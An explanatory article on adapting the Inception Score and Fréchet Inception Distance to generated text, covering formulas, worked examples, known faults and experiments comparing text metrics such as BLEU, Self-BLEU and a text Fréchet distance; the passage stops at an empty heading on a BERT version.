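# Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance for text: judging generated and altered language with sentence embeddings

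## The two image metrics and what they need

The Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) automatically measure the quality of computer-generated images. Both take a large batch of images from a generator, pass each one through Inception, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and reduce the results to one number. Researchers introduced IS in 2016 and FID in 2017 for generative adversarial networks, then the leading image generators, and FID became the usual metric for later kinds of generator as well. Since 2018, other researchers have adapted both metrics to text by replacing Inception with a network that processes sentences.

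Both metrics are corpus-level scores, meaning they rate a whole collection rather than the individual items in it. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, call this kind of evaluation considerably coarser than rating outputs one at a time or in pairs.

### Judging a generator by its samples

A generative model learns from a set of examples, such as photographs, and then produces new ones that should look as if they came from the same source. A standard test for some models is to hold back some real examples and compute their likelihood, which is how probable the model makes them. A higher likelihood means a better fit.

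A generative adversarial network (GAN) provides no such number. Its generator turns random numbers directly into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, lists as a main disadvantage that there is "no explicit representation" of the generator's distribution. The generator can produce any number of images, but it does not give the probability of any of them. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes the likelihood as difficult, though not impossible, to estimate.

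The estimates have been unreliable. The Parzen window estimate, a common kind, draws samples from the model, puts a small bell-shaped bump of probability around each, and measures how much probability lands on real test images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, compared such estimates for models of handwritten digits. A crude model built by simple clustering scored 313, better than the 243 scored by the true distribution of the data, which makes the estimate a poor test of a model.

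Even an exact likelihood would not measure how good the images look. Theis and colleagues show this with a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. Nearly every sample is noise, but the log-likelihood is lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, about 4.61. Log-likelihoods can differ by thousands between models, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a poor likelihood on new ones.

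People can judge the samples themselves. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort real images from generated ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the workers were right 78.7% of the time about the best model's output, while the researchers were right more than 95% of the time. Results changed drastically when workers received feedback on their mistakes. A human score therefore depends on who is judging and how the task is set up, which is one reason to want an automatic score.

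An automatic score has to measure two properties, fidelity and diversity. Fidelity is how closely the generated items resemble real ones, and diversity is how much of the variety of the real data they cover. A generator can have high fidelity but low diversity, most plainly in mode collapse, when it fails to produce more than a few kinds of output. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator keeps producing different views of the same dog. Each of those pictures may be excellent, so someone who looks at them one at a time will not notice the problem.

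### What the classifier supplies

IS and FID both use a pretrained classifier, which the evaluator leaves unchanged. This is usually Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and milk cans.

IS and FID use different parts of the same network. IS uses the network's output, a list of 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, each giving the chance that the image belongs to a particular class. FID uses 2,048 numbers from the last pooling layer, close to the end of the network, that describe the image's content. These numbers are called features, and the whole list is an embedding, a vector that places the image at a point in a space where images with similar content tend to lie close together.

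Pixel distance matches human perception poorly, though comparing raw pixels would be simpler. Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by one or more pixels and looked up the closest training image after each shift. In their example, a barely visible shift of just two pixels made a different training image the closest match.

### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues started from two requirements. An image with a recognisable object in it should lead the classifier to put most of its probability on one class. Across many images, the classes should vary. They combined the two in one formula:

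IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) ] )

Here x is a generated image and y is a class label. p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities that Inception outputs for one image, and p(y) is the average of those lists over all the generated images. E is the average over images, and the exponential, exp, only spreads the values out to make them easier to compare.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

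KL( p || q ) = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

The sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as p puts more weight on classes where q puts little. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so the sum is not a distance in the strict sense.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and that half the generated images get the probabilities (1, 0) and half get (0, 1). The average p(y) is (0.5, 0.5), every image has a divergence of log 2 from it, and the score is 2, the maximum for two classes. If every image is a clear cat that gets (1, 0), p(y) is also (1, 0), so the divergence is zero and the score is 1, the minimum. If every image is a blur that gets (0.5, 0.5), the score is again 1. Images that get (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) in equal numbers score about 1.44.

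Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, split the logarithm of the score into H(y) − H(y|x), where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. H(y) is large when the classes are balanced over the whole batch, which people usually read as diversity. H(y|x) is small when each image gets one clear label, which people read as fidelity. With 1,000 classes, the score can range from 1 to 1,000. Because the score combines both terms in one number, a reader cannot recover the trade-off between them, an objection raised in *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018).

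Salimans and colleagues found that images with high Inception Scores were harder for people to tell from real ones. When they kept only the top 1% of samples by score, the workers' accuracy at spotting fakes dropped from 78.7% to 71.4%. The researchers recommended computing the score on about 50,000 images, because part of it measures diversity. Among whole collections, real images scored highest, and models that had even partly collapsed scored relatively low.

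The Inception Score is calculated from generated images alone, and real photographs matter only through the data used to train Inception. A generator meant to produce faces will therefore score higher if it produces sharp trucks, teapots and spaniels in equal numbers than if it produces faces. The Mode Score was meant to fix this by adding the class distribution of the generator's training data to the formula. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) presents it as addressing this drawback, but Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, had already found that the added terms cancel. In the form they analyse, the Mode Score equals the Inception Score.

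### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, added the real data to the evaluation. They passed all the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception and kept each image's embedding from the last pooling layer. This gives two clouds of points in the same space, and FID measures how far apart they are.

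To make this manageable they treated each cloud as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Two things describe a Gaussian completely. One is its mean, the centre of the cloud. The other is its covariance, a square table that holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. With m1 and S1 for the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, and m2 and S2 for the generated ones, the formula is:

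FID = ‖m1 − m2‖² + Tr( S1 + S2 − 2(S1 S2)^0.5 )

The first part is the squared straight-line distance between the two centres. In the second part, Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the power 0.5 is a matrix square root. This part is zero when the two clouds have the same spread and orientation. The whole expression is the squared Fréchet distance, also called the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two Gaussians. If every point of one cloud is paired with a point of the other so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, that average is the value of the formula. Lower is better, and the value is 0 only when the means and covariances agree exactly.

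With a single feature, the tables shrink to single numbers. Let the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the variances are 1 and 0.25. The first part of the formula is (0 − 1)² = 1. The second is 1 + 0.25 − 2 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.25, which is also the squared difference of the standard deviations, (1 − 0.5)². The total is 1.25. Most of this penalty comes from the difference in means, and the rest from the generator's output varying too little. A generator that had the right mean but always produced the same value would score (0 − 0)² + (1 − 0)² = 1, so FID penalises a loss of diversity even when the mean is correct.

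Heusel and colleagues argue that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. They kept only the first two of these averages, the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons", and chose the Gaussian because it assumes the least beyond them. The distance therefore misses any other differences in the distributions' shape. In the one-feature example, generated data split equally between −1 and 1 would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it would score 0 against a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation.

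They tested FID by damaging real images by degrees. They took CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and added noise, blurred the images, laid black rectangles over them, twisted them into swirls, flipped pixels to black or white, or replaced a quarter, a half and then three quarters of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage. They also turned the Inception Score into a distance, so that it too should have risen, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. The replacement test is especially hard for the Inception Score because photographs of many different objects bring in more classes than faces do, and a greater variety of classes raises the score.

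This is good evidence that FID tracks damage that makes an image look worse, but weaker evidence that it tracks the errors generators make, which may not resemble blur or black rectangles. FID also shares some weaknesses with the Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma point out that a model that memorises its training images can score well on most metrics of this family. FID's value also depends on the number of samples.

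### Known faults of the Inception Score

The Inception Score's most serious fault is that it does not measure diversity within a class. Suppose a generator can produce only 1,000 pictures, one flawless picture for each ImageNet class, and Inception assigns each to its class with probability 1. The average p(y) is then uniform, each picture has a divergence of log 1,000 from it, and the score is 1,000, the highest possible. Repeating each picture fifty times to make a batch of 50,000 leaves the score unchanged. Heusel and colleagues derive the same result as a bound. For a batch no larger than the number of classes, the score cannot exceed the number of images, and it reaches that limit when every image belongs to a different class and the classifier is certain and correct. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) also states that a generator with one high-quality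 sample per class would maximise the score.

The Inception Score can therefore reveal that a generator has stopped producing some classes, but not that it has lost variety within a class. A generator that always produces the same picture of a spaniel scores as well as one that produces ten thousand different ones. FID would normally differ between the two, because repeating one picture per class removes the variation within classes and so shrinks the covariance of the generated images' embeddings.

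Barratt and Sharma measured several other problems. One is that the score depends on which implementation of the classifier the evaluator uses. They scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with two implementations of Inception v3 whose accuracies on ImageNet were almost identical, 77.2% and 77.7%. The first gave 9.74 and the second 10.85, a gap of 11.5%. They argue that a gap this large can easily account for the improvements that new models claimed over old ones.

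Barratt and Sharma also found that ImageNet's classes fit other datasets poorly, including CIFAR-10, on which the score was first used. CIFAR-10 has plain categories such as cat, deer and truck, but the classes that Inception predicted most often for its images included "milk can", "threshing machine" and "fox squirrel". The predictions were also uncertain. The average entropy of the class probabilities was 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 images, which is closer to the 6.51 bits for random pixels than to the 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma conclude that the classifier should be trained on the same data as the generator under test. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had also found that neither half of the score works as claimed on CIFAR-10, but it regards the score as a whole as a working measure of diversity.

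The Inception Score can also be gamed. Salimans and colleagues had warned that it should serve only as a "rough guide", because a generator optimised for it would learn to produce adversarial examples, images with small alterations that push a classifier towards a chosen answer. Barratt and Sharma made such images by taking the output of a GAN and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of a target class, working through all 1,000 classes in turn. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals but scored 900, when the best published generators scored around 10. Starting from random noise, the same method reached 986.

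Their small calculation suggests that the problem is not only with Inception, since real data can miss the top score even with an ideal classifier. Suppose the real data are numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and the classifier is the best one possible. Some of the real data fall in the overlap, where the classifier is unsure, and this lowers their score. A generator that produces only extremely large positive and negative numbers gets a perfect score, because the classifier is certain about all of them.

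### What text lacks

Heusel and colleagues also trained one text generator, but they did not use FID to evaluate it because they thought FID "only works for images". Instead, they compared the frequencies of short runs of text in real and generated samples.

The most obvious requirement is a standard classifier. Anyone who computes IS or FID on images can use the same network with the same 1,000 classes, however imperfect these are. Text has no equivalent of ImageNet. Classifiers exist for sentiment, topic and many other things, but each has its own labels, and no agreed list covers what a sentence can be about. The CIFAR-10 results suggest how much this matters, since a mismatch between two collections of ordinary photographs was enough to make the labels nearly meaningless.

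Images also come in a fixed size, or software can scale them to one without changing what they show. Shortening a paragraph to five words loses content. A network that produces embeddings of equal length for short and long sentences has to condense the long ones more. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used sequences of one fixed length in *SeqGAN*, an early GAN for text. They noted that their discriminator could also take sequences of varying length if it kept only the strongest response of each feature across all positions. This discards where in the text the response occurred and how often.

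Finally, small changes to an image go unnoticed. *Simulation of an Elevator Group Control Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains that raising a pixel's colour value by one step makes no visible difference, whereas the same step in a numbered vocabulary may land on an unrelated word. This was first noticed as a problem in training. A GAN's generator improves through slight adjustments to its output, and Yu and colleagues observe that the dictionary probably has no word that corresponds to such an adjustment. The problem also affects evaluation. Heusel and colleagues could gradually add noise to a face and check that FID rose, but the smallest possible edit to a sentence is a whole character, and changing "now" to "not" can reverse the sentence's meaning.

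Text researchers relied instead on word overlap, mainly BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in human-written reference texts. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) added Self-BLEU to measure diversity. It calculates the BLEU score of each generated sentence against all the others and averages the results. A high Self-BLEU means the generated sentences are repetitive.

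The second score, Self-BLEU, is needed because BLEU ignores diversity. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a collapsed generator that repeats one sentence from the reference texts gets a BLEU of 100%. When Zhu and colleagues compared six generators trained on image captions, the one with the best BLEU on held-out captions for sequences of up to four words (0.355) also had the worst Self-BLEU (0.848). An ordinary language model without adversarial training scored 0.305 on BLEU and 0.583 on Self-BLEU. However, the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work that found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse. BLEU is also a flawed measure of quality because it counts only matching wording, so a well-formed sentence loses points for any phrase missing from the human-written references.

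## Scoring text by predicted class labels

The most direct way to adapt the Inception Score to text is to keep the formula and replace the image classifier with a text classifier. This score has no standard version, and published examples of its use are hard to find. Its faults help explain why researchers who wanted an image-style metric for text mostly adapted FID instead.

### Building the score

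The evaluator first chooses a set of labels, such as the topics of news articles or the sentiment of reviews. They then fine-tune a pretrained language network such as BERT as a classifier by training it further on texts that already have labels. For each generated sentence, the classifier outputs a list of probabilities, one per label. The Inception Score formula compares each sentence's list with the average list, exactly as for images.

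Suppose the labels are positive and negative, and the generator writes restaurant reviews. Half of them get the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and half get (0.1, 0.9), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence for each positive review is:

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The negative reviews have the same divergence by symmetry, so the score is exp(0.368), or about 1.44. The maximum for two labels is 2. If the classifier gives every review (0.9, 0.1), the average is also (0.9, 0.1), so every divergence is zero and the score is 1, even if the reviews are well written and varied.

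Barratt and Sharma show that the logarithm of the score is the mutual information between samples and labels, the average amount by which knowing a sample reduces uncertainty about its label. With two labels, this cannot exceed one bit, and it is about 0.53 bits for the reviews in the example. A review's subject matter and grammar affect the score only if they change the probabilities the classifier assigns to each sentiment.

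### Choosing the labels and training the classifier

For images, Zhou and colleagues also recommended training a separate classifier for each dataset. Alanov, Kochurov and colleagues (2019) did this for pictures of textures in *User-Controllable Multi-Texture Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks*, because they thought the ordinary Inception network made no sense for them. They took 116 scaly textures, removed duplicates by hand so that each texture had its own label, and trained a classifier that identified all of them correctly. The highest possible score was therefore 116. Their generator scored 103.96 when it produced each texture in turn. With textures selected at random, it scored 73.74, almost the same as an earlier model's 73.68. Counting the predicted labels was more informative, since it suggested that the earlier model was missing some textures and the new one was not.

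Textures suit this method because each one in the collection can be its own class. Sentences have no obvious classes, and the same batch would score differently with a sentiment classifier than with a topic classifier. Using a classifier trained on other kinds of data is also risky. *A Survey of Deep Learning Audio Generation Methods* (2024) warns that a classifier trained on ImageNet may be unable to sort spectrograms (pictures of sound) into meaningful categories, which lowers the score.

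The Inception Score is highest when all labels are equally common, even if they are not equally common in real text. *Learning Implicit Text Generation via Feature Matching* (Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, 2020) used a set of 178,000 negative and 268,000 positive Yelp reviews. If a classifier labelled all reviews correctly and with complete certainty, these real reviews would score 1.96, while a generator that produced equal numbers of each kind would score 2. The gap is small here, but if nine in ten real reviews were positive, they would score only 1.38. Zhou and colleagues proposed a replacement, the AM score, to deal with unevenly distributed classes.

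A less visible problem is poor calibration, meaning that a classifier's confidence does not match how often it is right. *TISE* (2021), a set of metrics for images generated from captions, found that a widely used bird classifier was under-confident. It corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constant is chosen to best fit labelled validation examples.

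The effect on a text score could be large. In the restaurant example, dividing the raw outputs by 2 turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.75, 0.25), and the score falls from 1.44 to 1.14. Dividing them by 0.5 gives about (0.99, 0.01), and the score rises to 1.87. Each review keeps the same most probable label in all three cases, so the classifier's accuracy does not change. Two groups with equally accurate sentiment classifiers could therefore report very different scores for the same reviews.

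### Scrambled, repeated and unfamiliar text

Randomly shuffling the words of the review "The soup was wonderful and the waiter was kind" does not change the probabilities from a classifier that only counts words, so the score stays the same. A network like BERT uses word order and might become less confident, but "wonderful" and "kind" could still be enough for it to predict a positive label. There seems to be no published measurement of how far shuffling would lower an Inception Score for text.

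The nearest evidence comes from images. In *Assessing Image and Text Generation with Topological Analysis and Fuzzy Logic*, Mordido, Niedermeier and Meinel (2021) added increasing amounts of random noise to three collections of real images. The Inception Score barely changed for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and rose for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This may be partly because their classifier was trained on ImageNet, which did not match any of the three collections. A classifier fine-tuned on the kind of text being scored might do better.

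A generator can repeat itself and still earn the maximum score. If it produces only "I loved it" and "I hated it", in equal numbers, and the sentiment classifier is certain about both, it scores 2, the maximum for two classes. An image generator can do the same, but it needs 1,000 good pictures, one for each class, instead of two short sentences.

The Modified Inception Score adds a measure of diversity within classes. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) object in *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* that it still depends on the classifier's labels and does not separate diversity from quality.

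Good text can also lower the score if it does not fit the labels. "The restaurant opens at six" is a good sentence with no sentiment, so a well-calibrated classifier should give it probabilities close to (0.5, 0.5). At (0.5, 0.5), its divergence from the average is zero. If such sentences replaced a third of the reviews in the example, taken equally from the positive and negative halves, the score would drop from 1.44 to 1.28.

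Zhu, Mogadala and Klakow (2019), in *Image Manipulation with Natural Language using Two-sided Attentive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, ran into this problem with edited photographs of birds. Their system changes a bird's appearance to match a written description. For instance, it might turn a black crow red, though no species in the classifier's training data looks like that. In their example, the classifier gave the original photograph's species a probability of about 80%, but its probabilities for the edited versions were nearly uniform, even though the researchers thought the pictures looked realistic. They decided against both IS and FID and asked people to rank the images. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the reasoning applies to any classifier with a fixed list of labels.

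### Why researchers preferred features

A search for "Inception Score" and "text" mostly finds work on generating images from captions. *BLM-SGAN* (2026), for example, uses the score to evaluate images of birds generated from written descriptions. The classifier processes only the images, not the descriptions.

Two studies that evaluated generated text could have used the Inception Score but did not. Mordido and colleagues used it in their image experiments, but when they compared ten text generators, they converted each sentence into an embedding and used feature-based metrics instead. Padhi and colleagues had a trained sentiment classifier, yet they evaluated their unconditional text generators with BLEU, Self-BLEU and a text Fréchet distance, which applies the FID formula to sentence embeddings.

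Neither paper gives a reason for the choice, but the faults above suggest several. An embedding does not require an agreed list of labels. It also keeps far more information than two probabilities, so two positive reviews about different meals can lie far apart, and a batch that repeats one of them will look different from a varied batch. A distance between embeddings also compares the generated text with a reference corpus, which the Inception Score never does. Fowl and colleagues say that the Inception Score is not adaptable to settings outside natural image classification. The texture experiment suggests that this is too strong, at least where clear classes exist.

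Some recent work uses neither labels nor sentence embeddings for text. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (Miele, Qin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its image generator with FID, but its text generator with generative perplexity and entropy. Generative perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under a separate language model, so lower is better. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) calculates it with GPT-2 Large on 512 generated samples and also reports average sentence entropy. Repetitive text can have good perplexity, but its entropy will be low. Together, the two metrics roughly cover what the two halves of the Inception Score measure, without using classes.

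### Checking for a requested label

Text classifiers became a common way to evaluate class-conditional generation, in which the generator is told which label to produce. If a user asks for positive reviews, for example, the evaluator counts how often a classifier labels the results positive. The Inception Score does not measure this agreement, because a confident prediction can raise the score even when the label is not the one requested. A generator that always wrote the opposite of what the user wanted could get the maximum Inception Score with an accuracy of 0%.

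Padhi and colleagues tested three versions of a conditional generator this way, with 10,000 sentences for each sentiment and a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The best version had an accuracy of 74.6%. Another version, which received the requested sentiment only through its random input, reached 49.5%, no better than guessing. This failure barely affected its BLEU scores. For sequences of up to three words, it scored 0.413 and 0.412 on the two sentiments, compared with 0.415 for a generator that ignored sentiment.

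Padhi and colleagues also used accuracy to evaluate style transfer, which here meant changing a review's sentiment while keeping its content. Accuracy alone is a poor guide for this task, since a system can ignore the original review and write any sentence with the right sentiment. One earlier system, BackTranslation, had an accuracy of 95.7% but a BLEU score of only 2.5 out of 100 against human rewrites. Another, StyleEmbedding, had a BLEU score of 21.1 but an accuracy of only 9.2%, probably because it left most reviews nearly unchanged. Their own best system reached an accuracy of 96.4% and a BLEU score of 24.5. It was trained with a penalty whenever a style classifier failed to detect the target sentiment, which probably gave it some advantage on a test that uses the same kind of classifier.

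### Telling real text from generated text

A classifier can also be trained with just two labels, real and generated. This removes the need to choose topics or sentiments and brings real text into the comparison. In *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems*, Çano and Bojar (2020) proposed replacing human ratings of naturalness with an automatic procedure for telling texts apart. *Naturalness Evaluation of Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialogues using BERT* (2021) took a related approach, fine-tuning BERT to judge the naturalness of a single sentence given a reference sentence.

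Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Discrepancy*, turned the idea into a corpus-level score. Their starting point was a definition of how far the generator's distribution of sentences is from the real one:

DD = ½ Σ | p_real(x) − p_gen(x) |

The sum runs over all possible sentences x. The value is 0 when the generator gives every sentence its true probability and 1 when the two distributions have no sentences in common. Nobody knows the true probability of a real sentence, so the sum cannot be calculated directly. However, DD is also related to the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which would call a sentence real whenever p_real(x) is at least as large as p_gen(x). If its accuracy on equal numbers of real and generated sentences is a, then DD = 2a − 1, so guessing (50% accuracy) gives 0 and 100% accuracy gives 1. Cai and colleagues therefore trained a classifier until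 its accuracy stopped improving and put its accuracy on unseen sentences into the formula.

They tested the method on ten generators, five LSTMs (an older kind of language network) and five versions of GPT-2. The five models in each group were trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a collection of news sentences. They assumed that more training data makes a better generator and checked whether each metric ranked the models in that order. In a second experiment, they used text generated by another GPT-2 model as the "real" text. Because that model's probabilities are known, they could calculate the true DD of all ten generators and use the resulting ranking as the correct one. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The language model score measures how probable a language model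 finds the generated sentences.

| Metric | Real news, five LSTMs | Real news, five GPT-2 models | Synthetic text, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional discrepancy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Text Fréchet distance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Language model score | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The ranking is perfect, but ten generators of two types are a small test, and the estimates were far too low. On the synthetic text, the true values ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, while the estimates ranged from 0.192 to 0.442. For the best generator, an ideal classifier would have been right about 97% of the time, but the trained one was right 59.6% of the time. A stronger classifier would have given a higher estimate for the same sentences. The estimates can therefore rank generators that face the same classifier with the same amount of training data, but an estimate of 0.2 does not mean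 a generator is close to real text.

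## The Fréchet distance on sentence embeddings

The text Fréchet distance uses embeddings from a sentence encoder, a trained network that turns a sentence or passage into a fixed-length vector. The metric first appeared in 2018 and has had several names since. Most reflect a change of encoder, though some versions also change the formula.

### Computing the distance

The evaluator first draws two sets of sentences of equal size, one from the generator and one from a reference corpus of human-written text. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the metric, used 10,000 sentences per set and took the real ones from a test set that the generators had not trained on.

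The encoder then converts each sentence into an embedding. Cífka and colleagues used InferSent, which produces 4,096 numbers for a sentence of any length. Each set becomes a table with 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The average of each column gives the mean. The covariance is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, and because it is symmetric, about 8.4 million of its entries are distinct.

Finally, the evaluator puts the two means and two covariances into the same formula as for images. The slow step is the square root of S1 S2, since the product of two covariance tables is usually not symmetric. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes it as the main bottleneck in calculating p-values for the distance. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives the formula in a form that avoids the problem:

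FD = ‖m1 − m2‖² + Tr( S1 + S2 − 2(S1^0.5 S2 S1^0.5)^0.5 )

The matrix under the outer root is now symmetric, and its root has the same trace as before, so the distance does not change.

The covariance matters because a generator can get every feature right separately and still combine them wrongly. Suppose an encoder has only two features, one for how much a restaurant review discusses the food and one for how positive it is. In the real reviews, each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, because people mostly discuss the food when they liked it. The generator matches both means and both variances, but in its reviews positivity is unrelated to how much they discuss the food, so the correlation is 0. The first part of the formula, which compares the means, is then zero. In the second part, the trace of the square root is √1.8 + √0.2, or about 1.79, and the distance is 4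 − 2 × 1.79 ≈ 0.42. The same arithmetic applies to a real encoder, although its features seldom have such plain meanings.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) calls the two parts of the formula "mean shift" and "covariance mismatch". As with images, the metric misses any difference that affects neither part.

### The first scores

Two papers introduced the Fréchet distance as a measure for text within a few months of each other in 2018. Each paper's lead author was an intern at Google in Zurich, and Aliaksei Severyn of Google co-wrote both.

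Cífka and colleagues compared autoencoders, networks that compress a sentence into a short vector and then try to reconstruct it. Given a random vector, such a network writes a new sentence. They trained about a dozen versions on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries. Besides the Fréchet distance, they used two scores based on language models, and lower is better for both. The first score measures how poorly a language model trained on the generated sentences predicts real ones, and it rises if the generator leaves things out. The second measures how unpredictable the generated sentences are to a language model trained on news.

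Safe, repetitive text does well on the second score, but the Fréchet distance can correct for this. One autoencoder's sentences scored 59.59, the best result and well below the 75.38 of real sentences. Cífka and colleagues regard a score below that of real text as a clear sign of mode collapse. The language model trained on this autoencoder's output was the worst at predicting real sentences. The autoencoder's Fréchet distance was 1.244, the second highest in the comparison, while an ordinary language model had a distance of 0.627.

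The distance was less helpful in milder cases. A closely related autoencoder also produced text more predictable than real news, with a predictability score of 65.46, yet its distance of 0.656 was the lowest of any autoencoder. Three others had distances within 0.008 of this, although their predictability scores ranged from 66.73 to 82.34. If the autoencoder with the lowest distance had partly collapsed, the distance did not show it.

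### Removing topics, dropping words and swapping words

Cífka and colleagues used the metric without first checking what it responds to. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) checked this in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* by damaging real text in controlled ways, much as Heusel and colleagues had done with photographs of faces.

One experiment imitated mode collapse using MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by topic, such as fiction. Sentences drawn from only some of the topics were compared with a reference set covering every topic. Results varied when few topics were left, so the scores were averaged over five runs. The Fréchet distance rose sharply as more topics were removed, while BLEU barely changed and Self-BLEU also failed to detect the problem.

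Every sentence in the test was real, so a sentence about travel still shares many short word sequences with the reference set even when all the fiction has gone, and BLEU stays about the same. The remaining sentences also still differ from one another, so there is no repetition for Self-BLEU to detect. An encoder trained to represent meaning is more likely to place travel and fiction in different regions, and removing one of them then changes both the mean and the covariance. The test favours the Fréchet distance in one respect, because InferSent was trained on sentence pairs of this kind, but Semeniuta and colleagues got comparable results with two other encoders.

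In the second test, they deleted each word with a certain probability. Heavy deletion raised the Fréchet distance considerably but had little effect on BLEU. In the third, they randomly swapped the positions of a fraction of the words in each sentence, which affected BLEU more than the Fréchet distance.

Semeniuta and colleagues blame the encoder for the weak response to swapping. InferSent reads a sentence in both directions and then applies max pooling, which keeps only the highest value each feature reaches at any position. They suspect that this made it largely insensitive to word order. Whatever the cause, a low distance computed with InferSent is weak evidence that a generator puts words in the right order.

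Their last test used text from real generators instead of damaged text. They trained three language models, each with a single hidden layer, of 32, 256 and 1,024 units. The larger models predicted text better. The Fréchet distance generally ranked the three in the expected order and also ranked earlier and later stages of each model's training correctly. So did the reverse language model score, which is another name for the first of the two language model scores in the autoencoder study. This score was usually more sensitive than the Fréchet distance, and it responded to missing topics, dropped words and swapped words. However, it requires training a new language model for every evaluation. Semeniuta and colleagues thought this took far too much computation for tuning, so they tuned their generators with the Fréchet distance.

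### GANs against an ordinary language model

At the time, several papers reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models, usually based on BLEU and a single best run. Semeniuta and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 600,000 sentences from SNLI, a collection similar to MultiNLI. They ran up to 100 trials of each type of model with randomly chosen settings, then retrained the best version seven times and averaged the results.

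| Model | BLEU (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Reverse language model score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.204 | 0.273 | 80.3 |
| SeqGAN, reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 94.6 |
| SeqGAN, reward per word | 0.192 | 0.364 | 80.7 |
| SeqGAN, with trial continuations | 0.213 | 0.348 | 106.6 |
| LeakGAN, discriminator's state only | 0.219 | 0.400 | 114.3 |
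| LeakGAN, generator's state only | 0.193 | 0.385 | 87.4 |
| LeakGAN, both states | 0.210 | 0.352 | 99.5 |
| Conv-LSTM GAN | 0.197 | 1.464 | 2,273 |
| Conv-Deconv GAN | 0.080 | 1.810 | 4,000 |

The ordinary language model and the Conv-LSTM GAN have nearly the same BLEU, 0.204 and 0.197, but the GAN's Fréchet distance is more than five times as large. The Fréchet distance is clearly the more accurate metric for this pair, since one of the language model's samples is "the man is walking towards the fountain", while one of the GAN's is "the children is at a red man man white whiteing".

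BLEU would also have led to a different conclusion about GANs in general. Four of the six SeqGAN and LeakGAN versions beat the ordinary language model on BLEU, but none beat it on Fréchet distance. These GANs started from a fully trained ordinary language model, and the search for good settings kept selecting very low learning rates for the generator. The best distances therefore came from GAN training that changed the starting model very little.

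Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model. The best SeqGAN's sentences were slightly more predictable and got slightly higher human ratings, so they did not claim that the language model was better than that GAN either. They warned that reporting only the Fréchet distance would have biased the comparison towards the language model.

### The BERT version

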